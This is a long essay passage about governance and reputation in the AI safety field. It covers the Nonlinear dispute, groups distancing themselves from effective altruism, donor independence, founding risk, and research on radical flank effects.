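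Alice and Chloe also said they had to do all the household chores because the founders considered their time less valuable. Nonlinear said that chores were part of Chloe's job as an assistant and that she knew this before accepting the job. It added that, according to her own records, assistant work took up only about a tenth of her time.

Chloe and the founders agree that she drove in Puerto Rico for one or two months without a licence. She said the founders strongly encouraged it because her job involved errands by car. The founders said she had been excited to learn and that the usual fine was between $25 and $500. Chloe agreed that she had wanted to learn, partly to get away from the team. The founders' answer about fines doesn't address the larger risk that an unlicensed driver might hurt someone.

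### Threats and retaliation

Pace treated the alleged intimidation as the most serious matter. In *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation*, he wrote that he could have forgiven much of the rest if the founders had apologised. He reported that both employees feared speaking out would harm their careers, and he read messages from Woods to Alice as a veiled threat to destroy Alice's career.

Nonlinear says that Alice had spent months spreading damaging falsehoods. Woods asked her to stop, and warned that if Alice didn't, Woods would have to defend herself by telling her side, which would end Alice's career. Nonlinear argues that it is often kinder to warn people before going public about them.

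In both accounts, Woods told Alice that her career depended on what she said about Nonlinear. The accounts differ on whether Alice was telling the truth. Even if some of her claims were false, the warning could also have kept her quiet about her true complaints, because she couldn't be sure which ones Woods would regard as lies.

One of Pace's anonymous sources also said Emerson Spartz had talked of using legal grey areas to crush his enemies, including hiring someone to stalk them. Spartz denied saying this and suggested he had been describing what other people might do in a conflict.

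Shortly before Pace published, Nonlinear openly threatened to sue Lightcone for defamation unless he first gave Nonlinear a week to assemble its evidence.

### Was the investigation fair?

Pace spent about 320 hours over six months on the investigation, and interviewed ten to fifteen people who had dealt with the founders. *Effective Aspersions* objects that he spent very little of this time with the founders. He gave them less than a week's notice of publication, and had a three-hour call with them about 60 hours before the planned date. They asked for another week, and he and his colleague Oliver Habryka refused.

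Spencer Greenberg, one of the advisers Nonlinear had named in 2021, saw a draft the day before publication and warned that it contained errors. Pace corrected some of them. Two hours before publication, Greenberg sent messages that contradicted another claim, but Lightcone decided it was too late to make changes.

Lightcone hurried because its sources feared retaliation and knew the publication date, and because it saw the threat to sue as intimidation. Habryka also said that the standard critics wanted would have prevented Lightcone from ever publishing. *Effective Aspersions*, however, argues that an article isn't ready while evidence against it is still arriving.

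The two of them agreed on a hypothetical version of the case, and the author put it to three journalists. One said she would delay publication. Another said it depended on how well the accused could support their denials, which they should be able to do fairly quickly. The third advised against promising sources a date and said whether to allow more time was a judgement call. Two of the three were the author's bosses. Their answers don't show that every journalist would have waited, but a week was a short delay after six months of work, and some of the errors were easy to fix. For example, Pace had written that only Alice went through Nonlinear's incubator, while Nonlinear counted five others.

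*Effective Aspersions* also defends the threat to sue as a legitimate response by people who believed they were about to be libelled. A commenter replied that recent successful libel cases concerned far worse conduct, such as Alex Jones's claim that the Sandy Hook school shooting was fake.

When the rebuttal came out, Pace said he planned to compare it with his article and acknowledge anything he had got wrong. The rebuttal made serious counter-accusations against Alice with the details removed, so readers couldn't check them. No independent inquiry seems to have settled what the founders promised, how free the employees were to live elsewhere, or whether Alice had been spreading lies.

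### What might have caught the problem?

A founder can learn from this case without deciding whom to believe. Nonlinear said that living and working with its employees was an experiment that had gone poorly, and that it would not do so again. *Effective Aspersions* calls the trouble predictable when young people live and travel with their bosses. Pace thought teams should still be free to try unusual arrangements, but not so many at once.

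The precautions of 2021 didn't cover any of this. The advisers were supposed to look for dangers in Nonlinear's interventions, and the founders probably didn't think of their household as one. There is no public sign that Nonlinear's projects, such as an audio library of forum posts, damaged the field, so the case is weak evidence on whether advisers and consultation prevent harmful projects. But it shows that founders who sincerely worry about harming the world can still manage people in a way that ends badly.

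A written contract would have helped Alice most, because the founders would have had to decide whether she was an employee and who controlled her project. If Nonlinear is right that Chloe already had a contract, it is less clear that one would have helped her. She complained of constant uncertainty about small things, such as a laptop that she said Emerson Spartz had bought her and later counted towards her January pay. Pace recommended a legal employment contract, a salary paid into the employee's own bank account, and written financial agreements that the employee keeps. These steps would have prevented most of the argument about money, but probably not the one about retaliation.

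The employees needed someone who could overrule the founders. Nonlinear became a separate corporation in 2022, and its tax return for that year, which Siviq republishes, lists Emerson Spartz, Drew Spartz and their father as its three directors. None was independent, and the organisation had no whistleblower policy. Its conflict-of-interest policy dealt with directors' financial interests. An employee with a complaint about one brother could have taken it only to the other brother or their father.

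An independent director would have given the employees someone else to complain to, provided they knew who she was and trusted her. A fiscal sponsor could have done the same, but only if its agreement with Nonlinear let employees complain to it. Before Nonlinear set up its own corporation, its sponsor was Rethink Charity, whose role was to accept grants, pass them on and monitor progress reports. Rethink Charity's board did not govern Nonlinear.

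According to *Effective Aspersions*, the former employees complained to the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2022 but asked it not to tell Nonlinear. The centre later stopped inviting Nonlinear to present at its conferences. This was unsatisfactory for both sides because the employees still felt unsafe and the founders lost opportunities over accusations they couldn't answer.

Pace compared the centre's Community Health team, which handles such complaints, to an "institutionalized whisper network". Four people helped him only on condition that he not share their information with the team. Chana, a manager on the team, replied that the team uses what it learns to advise people more often than Pace suggested. But she said it did not see pursuing justice as its mission, and sometimes could not act because a complainant would not let it ask the other side for their account. An employee who wants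 a ruling on unpaid wages or a threat therefore has to go elsewhere.

Funders were probably in the best position to help. Before paying, they could have asked to see a staff contract and to speak to a director from outside the family. This would have taken much less time than evaluating Nonlinear's research plans, and the founders would have had a strong incentive to fix whatever was missing. It is not publicly known whether either main funder asked.

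### What has Nonlinear done since?

Nonlinear's income fell from $731,646 in 2023 to $64,578 in 2024, according to Siviq. Nonlinear told the tax authorities that it had moved from supporting technical research to public awareness and education. It was mostly funding its own projects by then, so it had less need to raise money for other people's. The allegations may also have put donors off, but the tax return doesn't show how much. Nonlinear still had about $756,000 at the end of 2024, so it was not about to close.

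Nonlinear's work in 2024 included contests for essays and book reviews. It reported no employees, though it paid Drew Spartz $30,000 as president and used contractors. Its board consisted of the same three relatives, and it still had no whistleblower policy. The lack of a policy may have mattered less than in 2022 because there were no employees to protect, but contractors can also have complaints.

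Spartz has also offered a joint application that let people apply to more than 50 AI safety funders at once, and he now makes videos about AI. Social Discovery's *Species*, a page about his YouTube channel, describes the channel as strongly emphasising worst cases, such as AI takeover and human extinction, and lists a new video from May 2026. A popular channel reaches far more outsiders than a small grantmaker does, so any mistakes in the videos would be more likely to affect the field's reputation.

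### Did the rest of the field suffer?

The argument took place mainly on the EA Forum and LessWrong, and there is little sign that it reached officials or the public. None of the charges that journalists quoted from the 2026 memo against EA concerned Nonlinear, though the organisation may have been too obscure to be worth attacking.

The field lost a lot of working time. Habryka estimated that Lightcone's staff had spent about 1,000 hours on the investigation, roughly six months of full-time work for one person. Nonlinear then spent three months preparing its reply. Some of this was worthwhile if it warned people about a bad employer or cleared a good one, but readers still couldn't be sure which Nonlinear was.

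The blame also spread to organisations that had tried to deal with the complaints. Pace thought the field would probably be better off without the Community Health team, because people wrongly expected it to protect them. *Effective Aspersions*, written by someone who had never heard of Nonlinear or Lightcone before December 2023, criticised Lightcone for carelessness and the wider EA and LessWrong communities for accepting methods they would have condemned in a newspaper. After reading both sides' posts, the writer thought less of the whole group, mainly because of how its members had investigated the allegations and reacted to them.

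After reading the allegations, some young people may have decided not to work for a small AI safety organisation, and others may have asked for a proper contract before taking a job, but nobody has measured either effect.

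## Should a new organisation distance itself from effective altruism?

The Nonlinear dispute made at least one outsider think less of EA as a whole, and a founder could reasonably decide to avoid the movement altogether. Many AI safety founders can't fully do this, because they met their colleagues at EA conferences or took their first grant from a foundation with roots in the movement.

A reporter, an official or a job applicant will eventually ask a founder whose organisation has ties to effective altruism (EA) whether it is part of the movement. She can say yes, say that the organisation doesn't consider itself part of EA and then list its ties, avoid the subject, or deny any connection.

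What a founder says about her organisation's ties to effective altruism affects only what other people know. If she deletes "effective altruism" from its website but keeps the same donor, staff and board, the organisation is as dependent on the movement as before. To make it more independent, she has to find other donors, hire from elsewhere and appoint directors who have no stake in the movement.

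### What Anthropic's leaders said

Anthropic is far larger than a start-up, but its leaders have made the best-known attempt to distance an organisation from effective altruism (EA). Curi and Caputo recount that its president, Daniela Amodei, told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and that the early employee Amanda Askell said EA was "not a theme of the organization". Amodei added that she was no expert on EA and thought the term was a bit outdated. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, has also told interviewers that he isn't a member of the movement.

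Some effective altruists found these answers misleading. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, had co-founded two of the movement's main institutions. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the movement's giving pledge. In 2025 the trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors included Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Defenders replied that the pledge was more than ten years old, that people can leave a movement, and that many people give to charity without joining one.

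The defenders have a point, since only Daniela Amodei can say what she identifies with. But a reader who saw only the two quotations would not have guessed the company had these ties. In a later interview, she compared her position to overlapping with a political ideology without having a political affiliation, which fits the facts much better.

Anthropic caused itself a smaller problem by not announcing that it had hired Karnofsky in January 2025. The next month, after he had updated his LinkedIn profile, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had "quietly hired" its president's husband. Companies seldom announce a new member of technical staff, so Anthropic may not have been secretive, but it left the reporter to decide how to describe the hire.

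The 2026 memo against EA still named both Amodeis, so their denials didn't protect them. The denials may not have made things worse either, because the memo's author had political reasons to attack Anthropic and could have used an admission against them just as easily.

### Why Open Philanthropy changed its name

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) gives three main reasons. First, it had worked for most of its history as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and many outsiders thought the two were the same. This was awkward now that it wanted to advise other wealthy donors. Second, people confused it with better-known organisations. Third, "open" had partly referred to its unusual transparency, such as publishing notes from nearly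 every conversation with experts, which it had found hard to keep up as it grew.

Neither this account nor the chief executive's essay on the change mentions EA. The stated reasons fit what the organisation was doing, though outsiders may suspect that it also wanted to escape the label. In the essay, Coefficient Giving (2025) reports directing more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 by mid-November. It is less clear how far this change in donors extends to AI safety. The two large shared funds in the essay are for lead poisoning and economic growth, and an AI safety group with a grant from Coefficient Giving may still get most of its money from Moskovitz and Tuna.

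Reporters still mentioned the old connection after the name changed. The Chronicle of Philanthropy covered the change and noted that the organisation had funded the EA community, among other things. Hostile writers are even less likely to drop the connection. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* says that scandals led many effective altruists to renounce the name, but that "the ideas endure" and that six EA-aligned grantmakers gave out $1.25 billion in 2025.

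### Reasons to keep a distance

A new organisation that distances itself from effective altruism could keep readers focused on whether its proposals would work. If an aide reading a proposal for testing AI models first learns that effective altruists wrote it, she may start thinking about shrimp welfare or Sam Bankman-Fried instead. Distance could also protect the organisation from other people's scandals, since people can distrust a group just because it shares a name with one they already distrust.

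The label "effective altruist" would also be inaccurate for some founders. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, writes that AI safety now has its own training programmes and that many people join because they worry about AI, not because of EA. She thinks AI safety is becoming a separate movement in practice. Many of the people she knows who work on computer chips or cybersecurity would rather not be called "AI safety" either. A founder who has never been to an EA meeting can be open without calling herself an effective altruist.

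Former members are dropping the name too. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. According to the essay, they think the field needs political alliances too large for a niche ideology. The essay warns that taking this approach too far is dangerous.

Some critics want distance from EA because of its ties to the AI companies rather than its image. Williams thinks EA has grown too close to them and wants "humanists" to take the lead instead. In *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, an advocate breaks with EA and complains of having tried to influence people on "the AI industry's money and glory payroll". One reader objected, saying they had given $30,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, partly because of the advocate's earlier posts.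 Another cited a survey in which only 5% of EA Forum users wanted to accelerate AI.

These replies address what members believe, but funding is a harder problem. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and some of that may well go to charities linked to EA. A group that writes rules for AI companies has a conflict of interest if its donor stands to gain or lose from those rules. Disclosing the conflict lets readers allow for it, but the group can remove it only by getting its money elsewhere.

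Two organisations have set funding limits that outsiders can understand. Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, says it has not accepted payment from the leading AI companies for running evaluations. This is expensive, because METR competes with those companies for staff and has to fund salaries from other sources. GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) grew, now has separate finances, staff and directors (GiveWell, 2017). It limits support from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures to 20% of its operating expenses. But GiveWell was ten years old when the two separated, and had had time to find other donors.

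### The charge of hidden coordination

If a founder keeps quiet about her ties to effective altruism, someone else may describe them. In October 2026, the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper, described the ties of several groups. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown of AI. Much of the article concerns *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter signed by 1,300 employees of leading American AI companies. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped with the letter.

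Wang connected Guidelight's two leaders to EA through their past jobs and political donations, and one of them also through an EA Forum account and a talk at a 2016 conference. He connected Encode to EA through the list of financial supporters that Encode publishes.

These facts show that some of the people knew each other and shared donors, but not that anyone planned the campaign in secret or that a donor told anyone what to write. Some of the links are also weak. Wang points out that Page Hedley of Guidelight was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from FTX's Future Fund, but Hedley held that job from 2024 to 2025, after the fund collapsed in 2022. The two groups had to coordinate to help with the same open letter, and their part in it was not secret, since Wang quotes a statement that they gave it "organizational support".

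A month earlier, Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) had answered a similar charge. Johnston conceded that many well-funded groups were trying to draw public attention to AI risk, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. But he argued that people in the AI industry and political groups were spreading the claim that the campaign was bought for their own reasons. His argument explains why the charge spread so widely, but accusers with bad motives can still be right about who funds whom.

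In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answers a different version of the accusation, that AI companies exaggerate the danger to sell products or win favourable regulation. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. This is good evidence that the worry extends far beyond EA-funded groups, but it doesn't show who organised a particular letter.

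Individuals face the same suspicion. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, which more than a hundred million people reportedly read within a day. Goertzel (2026), an AI researcher, alleged in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that an EA network had helped to orchestrate the publicity. Coxon had written that his resignation was "not a marketing stunt", and Goertzel accepted that Coxon's fears seemed heartfelt. Goertzel mainly objected that news reports had presented Coxon, who had long-standing fears about AI, as a programmer who had suddenly become alarmed. Those earlier fears were not discreditable, and they looked like a secret only because readers learned of them from a critic.

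Disclosing a donor doesn't prevent hostile coverage. The Tarbell Center, which runs a fellowship for journalists who cover AI, names Open Philanthropy as its largest donor. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* still criticised the fellowship. But because Tarbell had named the donor, the argument was about whether the money influenced the fellows' work. Readers can partly judge that from the articles, and the Examiner acknowledged that some of the fellows' headlines contained positive news about AI.

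### Who should defend the label?

When organisations with good reputations stop mentioning EA, the ones that still do become more prominent. Suppose outsiders know ten EA organisations, and rate eight of them 8 out of 10 and the other two 4. The average is 7.2. If four of the well-regarded ones drop the name, the remaining average falls to about 6.7, although nobody's work has become worse. The four that left may benefit, but they harm the reputation of the other six.

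Olvera writes that much of the EA movement has kept quiet during the administration's attacks, so outsiders judge it by a loud minority who believe AI will probably kill everyone. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* criticises much of EA for adopting a "PR mentality" after FTX collapsed.

Robinson wants to explain the movement more openly. In November 2026 he told reporters that EA's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them", and he saw the scrutiny as an opportunity because people had become curious, according to eNCA. The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped launch the movement, defends it by name. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, Singer (2026) says that most people familiar with its principles support it. Rethink Priorities' surveys support this claim, but very few Americans are familiar with the principles.

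Explaining EA is part of Robinson's job. But a small policy group may get twenty minutes with a senator, and spending ten of those minutes on charity evaluation would be a poor use of its "weirdness points". Forlini reports that critics of the administration regard the attacks on EA as a distraction from public concern about AI. A group that defends the movement at every meeting could add to that distraction. It can instead correct a false statement about itself and return to discussing its bill.

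### A small policy group with one main donor

Leila, an invented founder, runs a group of four that advises state legislators on testing AI models. It spends $500,000 a year, of which $400,000 comes from one foundation with roots in EA. One of her colleagues is active in EA. Leila went to a few meetings as a student, and the other two have no connection with it.

A founder who calls her group an effective altruism (EA) organisation will misdescribe most of her staff and may have to answer for opinions about animals that have nothing to do with her work. If she denies any connection with EA, a reporter can quickly disprove this by finding the group's grants from EA funders, because American private foundations must list their grants in public tax returns.

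Staying silent about ties to effective altruism can eventually lose a founder more support than disclosing them, even though silence is more tempting. Suppose she works with 40 legislative offices. Four would drop her if she disclosed her ties, and 15 would drop her if she stayed silent and a newspaper revealed them. If the chance of such a story is 10% each year, the chance of one within three years is 27%. Her expected loss from three years of silence is therefore about four offices, the same as from disclosure, and it keeps growing after that.

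These figures are invented, and a group that planned to close after a year might keep more offices by staying silent. But the calculation leaves out other organisations, which could suffer if the 15 offices began to wonder who was paying everyone else. It also leaves out legislators' fair claim to know who pays for the advice they get.

Leila therefore names the foundation on her website and on the first page of every report. She states what share of the group's income it provides, that it has roots in EA, and that its main donor has invested in an AI company. She adds that the group isn't part of the movement. She also states that the foundation has no say in the group's recommendations, after making sure that this is written into the grant agreement. She had planned to mention that one member of staff is active in EA, but everyone would know who that was because the group has only four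 people, so she asks her colleague first. The colleague would rather answer for herself, so Leila leaves the sentence out.

Becoming independent is much harder. To meet GiveWell's limit of 20% without cutting her budget, Leila would have to raise her other income from $100,000 to $400,000. If her other donors gave no more than they do now, she could accept only $25,000 from the foundation, and her budget would fall to $125,000. She decides to aim for half her budget from other donors within two years, which means finding another $150,000. In the meantime, she appoints two directors who have never worked for the foundation or anyone it funds, and starts saving six months' pay so she can afford to refuse a condition she dislikes.

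Then an AI company offers her $300,000 a year. Accepting would cut the foundation's share of her income to 20%, and nobody could call her group a front for effective altruism. But 60% would then come from a company whose models she wants the state to test, so she turns the offer down.

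## Does concern for reputation cost the field more than it saves?

Leila's group gave up $300,000 a year to avoid depending on an AI company, and may do less work as a result. Other precautions delay projects or stop them. Some people who run AI safety organisations think the field worries too much about harm and starts too few new groups.

### The case for more organisations

In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn had just started Apollo Research, which tests AI models, and was unhappy about how many good applicants it would have to turn away. In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (Hobbhahn, 2023), he guessed that people able to do useful work outnumbered the available places by between two and twenty to one. The lower figure counted only people who could contribute within a month, while the higher one included those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. He admitted that he had no solid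 method and was biased as a founder.

Hobbhahn thought a failed organisation would waste little, because many of its staff would otherwise have had no job in AI safety and they could take their new skills elsewhere. He wanted funders to pay small teams for about a year's research, even if the teams were fairly junior and had only a reasonable plan. He considered the danger that a new organisation would speed up AI, but argued that one with less than about $50 million probably couldn't train models close to the best. That argument doesn't cover reputational risk, because a small junior team could annoy an official with far less money.

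*AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025) made a similar case. Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, reported that applications from would-be researchers were growing 80% a year, while the number of working researchers grew only 25%. If both rates held for three years, applications would rise nearly sixfold and the number of researchers would only double. Kidd blamed a culture that gives founders less status than researchers, and grantmakers who had held back young organisations, sometimes deliberately. He called many of his claims "hot takes" and declared his own interest as a founder.

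One experienced MATS mentor replied that the field needs good founders but that encouraging beginners is a bad way to get them, because founders have nobody to defer to and often get no clear feedback when they are wrong. The mentor struggled to think of an organisation that had gone well without at least one very experienced co-founder. Kidd agreed that researchers should lead research organisations, but thought founders in areas such as advocacy and training might learn on the job. Learning on the job is riskier in advocacy, because legislators see the early mistakes.

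### The case for caution

A commenter called Cleo told Kidd that AI safety founders should avoid risk. Like the ARM Fund, Cleo contrasted AI safety projects with ordinary start-ups, whose investors can lose only their money. Cleo argued that the possible harm from AI safety projects is unlimited, like the possible benefit, and that a collection of bold projects may do harm on average.

The most harmful project could even be one that achieves its aim. For example, a competent team might persuade an international regulator to certify AI models as safe before anyone knows how to test for safety. The team would have done what it promised its donors, but governments would trust a worthless certificate.

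*A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) includes bad regulation, activism that turns people against the cause, research that makes AI companies look safer than they are, and a loss of integrity as the field grows. Schmied also points out that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He puts the chance that the field's work has done more good than harm so far at 60%, but holds this guess very loosely.

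Schmied quotes Karnofsky, who thinks his own work is only slightly more likely than not to do good. Some of the harms Karnofsky has in mind start with small social missteps. He imagines someone who does great safety work, "but they really annoyed this one person", with disastrous results. This is a poor argument for caution in general. If the effects of a conversation are that unpredictable, a founder could also cause a disaster by avoiding one with someone she would have impressed.

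Recruiting offers a more concrete example. A commenter on Kidd's post had helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recruit in 2018–2020. The person the commenter saw change most clearly arrived with little interest in AI safety and left having decided to work on it. A few months later, this person took a job at OpenAI making AI more capable. Kidd replied that only about 2% of MATS alumni do such work at the leading companies.

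Habryka, whose organisation had investigated Nonlinear, was worried because he expected Kidd's advice to lead many young founders to sell AI companies training exercises for their models, with only a vague connection to safety. Kidd said he knew of only two such start-ups from the field, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted AI safety. Habryka answered that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more would follow.

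### When is a project worth the risk?

Suppose a project brings a benefit B if it goes well and does harm H to others if it goes badly, which happens with probability p. Its expected value is (1 − p)B − pH, which is positive when p is less than B/(B + H).

If the possible harm equals the possible benefit, the project is worth starting as long as the chance of harm is below 50%. If the harm is nine times as large as the benefit, the limit falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as large, to 1%.

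Kidd and Cleo could both accept this condition, but they disagree, mainly about what numbers to put into it. Kidd thinks most new safety groups would find it "relatively hard to have a significant negative impact" because so many people are already working to make AI more capable. His exceptions are a new frontier AI company and a "toxic advocacy org". Cleo thinks H can be enormous, and Habryka puts p much higher than Kidd does.

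Kidd's count of start-ups, which found two harmful organisations out of about 152, gives a crude estimate for p of roughly 1.3%. At that rate, founding would be worthwhile on average unless H was more than 75 times B. But the count covers only one kind of harm, and it leaves out the large AI companies. Habryka regards the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic as central examples of AI safety founders. Anyone who agrees, and who thinks those companies have made the world much more dangerous, will consider 75 a low threshold. The count also leaves out damaged reputations, since nobody records the meetings that officials decline.

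The condition also shows why founders and their colleagues can disagree without either being careless. The publicity campaign would earn its founder $3 million if it worked and cost each of the field's ten organisations $1 million if it failed. If she counts only her own loss, she should accept any chance of failure below 75%, but counting the whole field's $10 million loss lowers that limit to about 23%.

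A precaution is worth more when the possible harm is larger. The average value of a project can also be written as B − p(B + H), so cutting p from 15% to 5% adds a tenth of B + H. If H is nine times B, this gain equals B. If H is a quarter of B, the gain is an eighth of B. If the precaution is a delay that loses a quarter of B, it is well worth taking for the dangerous project but not for the fairly harmless one.

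### Can extreme groups help moderate ones?

Research on protest movements leaves it unclear whether a toxic advocacy group harms the other organisations in its field. Sociologists use "radical flank effect", a term Herbert Haines coined, for the effect, good or bad, that a movement's more extreme groups have on support for its moderate ones. Waging Nonviolence (2022) describes his study of donations to seven American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970, in which radical action seems to have brought more money to the moderates. Sympathy for civil rights was also growing in those years, so radical action may not explain all of the increase.

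Experiments can separate these causes. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two, with 2,772 participants in total. In one, people read about a climate group that either marched peacefully or damaged property and threw stones at the cars of fossil fuel company employees. They then read about a second, moderate group, which was always described the same way. Average support for the moderate group was 69 points when the first group was peaceful and 73 when it was violent. The violence made the moderate group look more reasonable, but it reduced support for the group that used it.

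Simpson and colleagues also varied what the first group demanded. Asking for an end to all fossil fuels within a year, rather than a gradual end to some uses over fifteen years, made that group less popular but had no significant effect on support for the moderates. This is mildly encouraging for AI safety, since a peaceful group that demands a permanent ban on superintelligence may lose support without much reducing support for more moderate groups. But the experiments made it easy to contrast the two groups, because participants read about them in quick succession and nobody claimed that they were really one group.

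The effect has also appeared outside the laboratory. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the motorway around London, and Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) studied the public's reaction in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*. According to Social Change Lab, which commissioned the polling, 1,415 people answered questions both before and after the protest. Support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, though a United Nations climate conference held at the same time may explain much of that rise. Support grew more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil, which is better evidence of the effect. There were also weak signs that people who already disliked climate groups became more hostile to climate policies.

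Other results are less favourable to the idea. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 485 people in Britain and 455 in the United States. In the British experiment, a violent group increased support for a moderate one. In the American experiment, the violent group lost support, but the moderate group did not gain significantly. *Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) repeated the British experiment with 127 Americans and found almost no effect. With that sample, Kane had a good chance of detecting an effect as big as the original but could easily have missed a smaller one.

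In a preregistered experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, *They're going too far* found that a radical group raised support for moderates only when the moderates distanced themselves from its actions instead of endorsing them. Stop AI did something similar by expelling the man who had allegedly talked of violence and by warning the police. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported that people inside the field condemned another attack linked to fears about AI, while some outsiders celebrated it.

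A radical group's effect on the reputation of moderates also depends on the audience. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) compared Fridays for Future, which mostly held authorised marches, with Last Generation, which blocked roads. It used a language model to judge the opinions in 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 readers' comments. For every ten extra articles about Last Generation in a month, the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future rose by 7% at left-leaning outlets and fell by 5% at right-leaning ones. These effects mostly faded over longer periods. At left-leaning outlets the effect reversed, as support for Fridays for Future in the comments grew more slowly after prolonged coverage of Last Generation than after coverage of Fridays for Future itself.

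This is worrying for a field that needs votes from both parties. A disruptive protest against an AI company might make a quiet policy group more attractive to legislators who already like it, and less attractive to those it still has to persuade. But people who comment on news articles are more opinionated than most, and legislators have professional reasons to tell groups apart.

Of the tactics radicals use, violence is the most dangerous to the rest of their movement. Chamberlain and Madsen's 2025 review, as summarised in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, found that radicals can help or harm moderates, but the reviewers thought harm more likely when the radicals use violence. Chenoweth and Schock examined 106 mostly peaceful campaigns with sweeping political aims between 1900 and 2006 in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*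 (2015). Armed struggle at the same time did not help these campaigns overall, and it was associated with lower public participation, which they needed to win.

Evidence is also mixed on whether extreme protest tactics harm the cause itself. Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which extreme tactics hurt the activists but not the wider movement. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports that such tactics did hurt the wider movement, including by lowering support for climate policies.

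These movements are much larger and better known than AI safety. Social Change Lab suggested that extreme groups may help moderates most when outsiders can easily tell the two apart. Many officials can't tell AI safety organisations apart, and opponents have good reason to blur the differences. Most of the faults that worry founders, such as badly researched reports, are also unrelated to radical protest, and nothing in this research suggests that incompetent organisations help competent ones.

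### Who pays for caution?

Concern for reputation probably hurts founders without contacts the most. Kidd says that grantmakers and other influential people spend time at a few shared offices, such as Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, which many would-be founders can't easily visit. He thinks he would have struggled to expand MATS if he hadn't made the right impression at a workshop in winter 2021–2022.

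A cautious funder can shut out strangers without any prejudice against them. Suppose she accepts only projects with less than a 10% chance of doing serious harm. Half of the founders she doesn't know carry a 4% risk and half carry a 20% risk, but she can't tell which are which. She therefore puts the risk at 12% for each of them and rejects them all. A founder who also carries a 4% risk, but has friends who can vouch for her, gets the money. Small trials help correct this because they let a stranger show that she is careful.

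Relying on friends can also damage the reputation it is supposed to protect. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the researcher Naomi Saphra compares outsiders' suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". This impression will be hard to change if the field hires and funds mainly people who already belong to it.

Habryka defended high barriers for a different reason. He argued that if a field attracts many people and then turns them away, some will feel cheated and learn to game the selection process. Another commenter added that newcomers need time to absorb what a field already knows, and that sorting through applications takes up experts' time. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in the summer of 2022 and 4.3% three years later. Kidd said measures of technical ability had risen throughout. Habryka thought quality had plainly fallen,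 and claimed that half of the participants couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human survival.

Kidd rejected that claim. Someone who had attended two of the programmes gave a more mixed account, saying that the later group had fewer outstanding people but also fewer very incompetent ones, and that most of its members were worried about extinction. Kidd and Habryka were partly measuring different things, since a programmer who can't explain the case for AI safety may do excellent work in a laboratory and still embarrass the field when speaking to a senator.

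Established groups can also object to projects they dislike by saying "this could harm the field", which is a more respectable objection than "I disagree with this". One of Kidd's commenters argued that safety non-profits get most of their feedback from funders, AI companies and local prestige, so ambitious founders will tend to make what those sources reward. A campaign against the AI companies could then look reckless to advisers with friends at those companies, whether or not it is.

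### Does guarding an image hide problems?

People who want to protect the field's image have a reason to keep its failures quiet. Some members of the EA movement discuss projects that did harm without naming them, because they don't want to attack well-meaning colleagues in public. Their silence is kind, but it prevents new founders from learning from those projects and makes p even harder to estimate. It can also leave people like Nonlinear's former employees, who feared for their careers, to decide alone whether to speak.

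Concern for respectability may also affect what organisations tell officials about AI. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, complains that most policy groups act as if their main problem were persuasion, and so worry about seeming respectable. Alfour, who devised a plan for the campaign group ControlAI to raise the risk of extinction directly with institutions, thinks most policymakers and ordinary people have never heard of the risk or of what it would take to prevent it. By September 2026 this was less true of the public, given how many Americans told pollsters that AI might threaten humanity, though it may still be true of the remedies. An official who hears only about "responsible innovation" from a group that privately expects a catastrophe doesn't learn its main concern, and may feel deceived if she finds out later.

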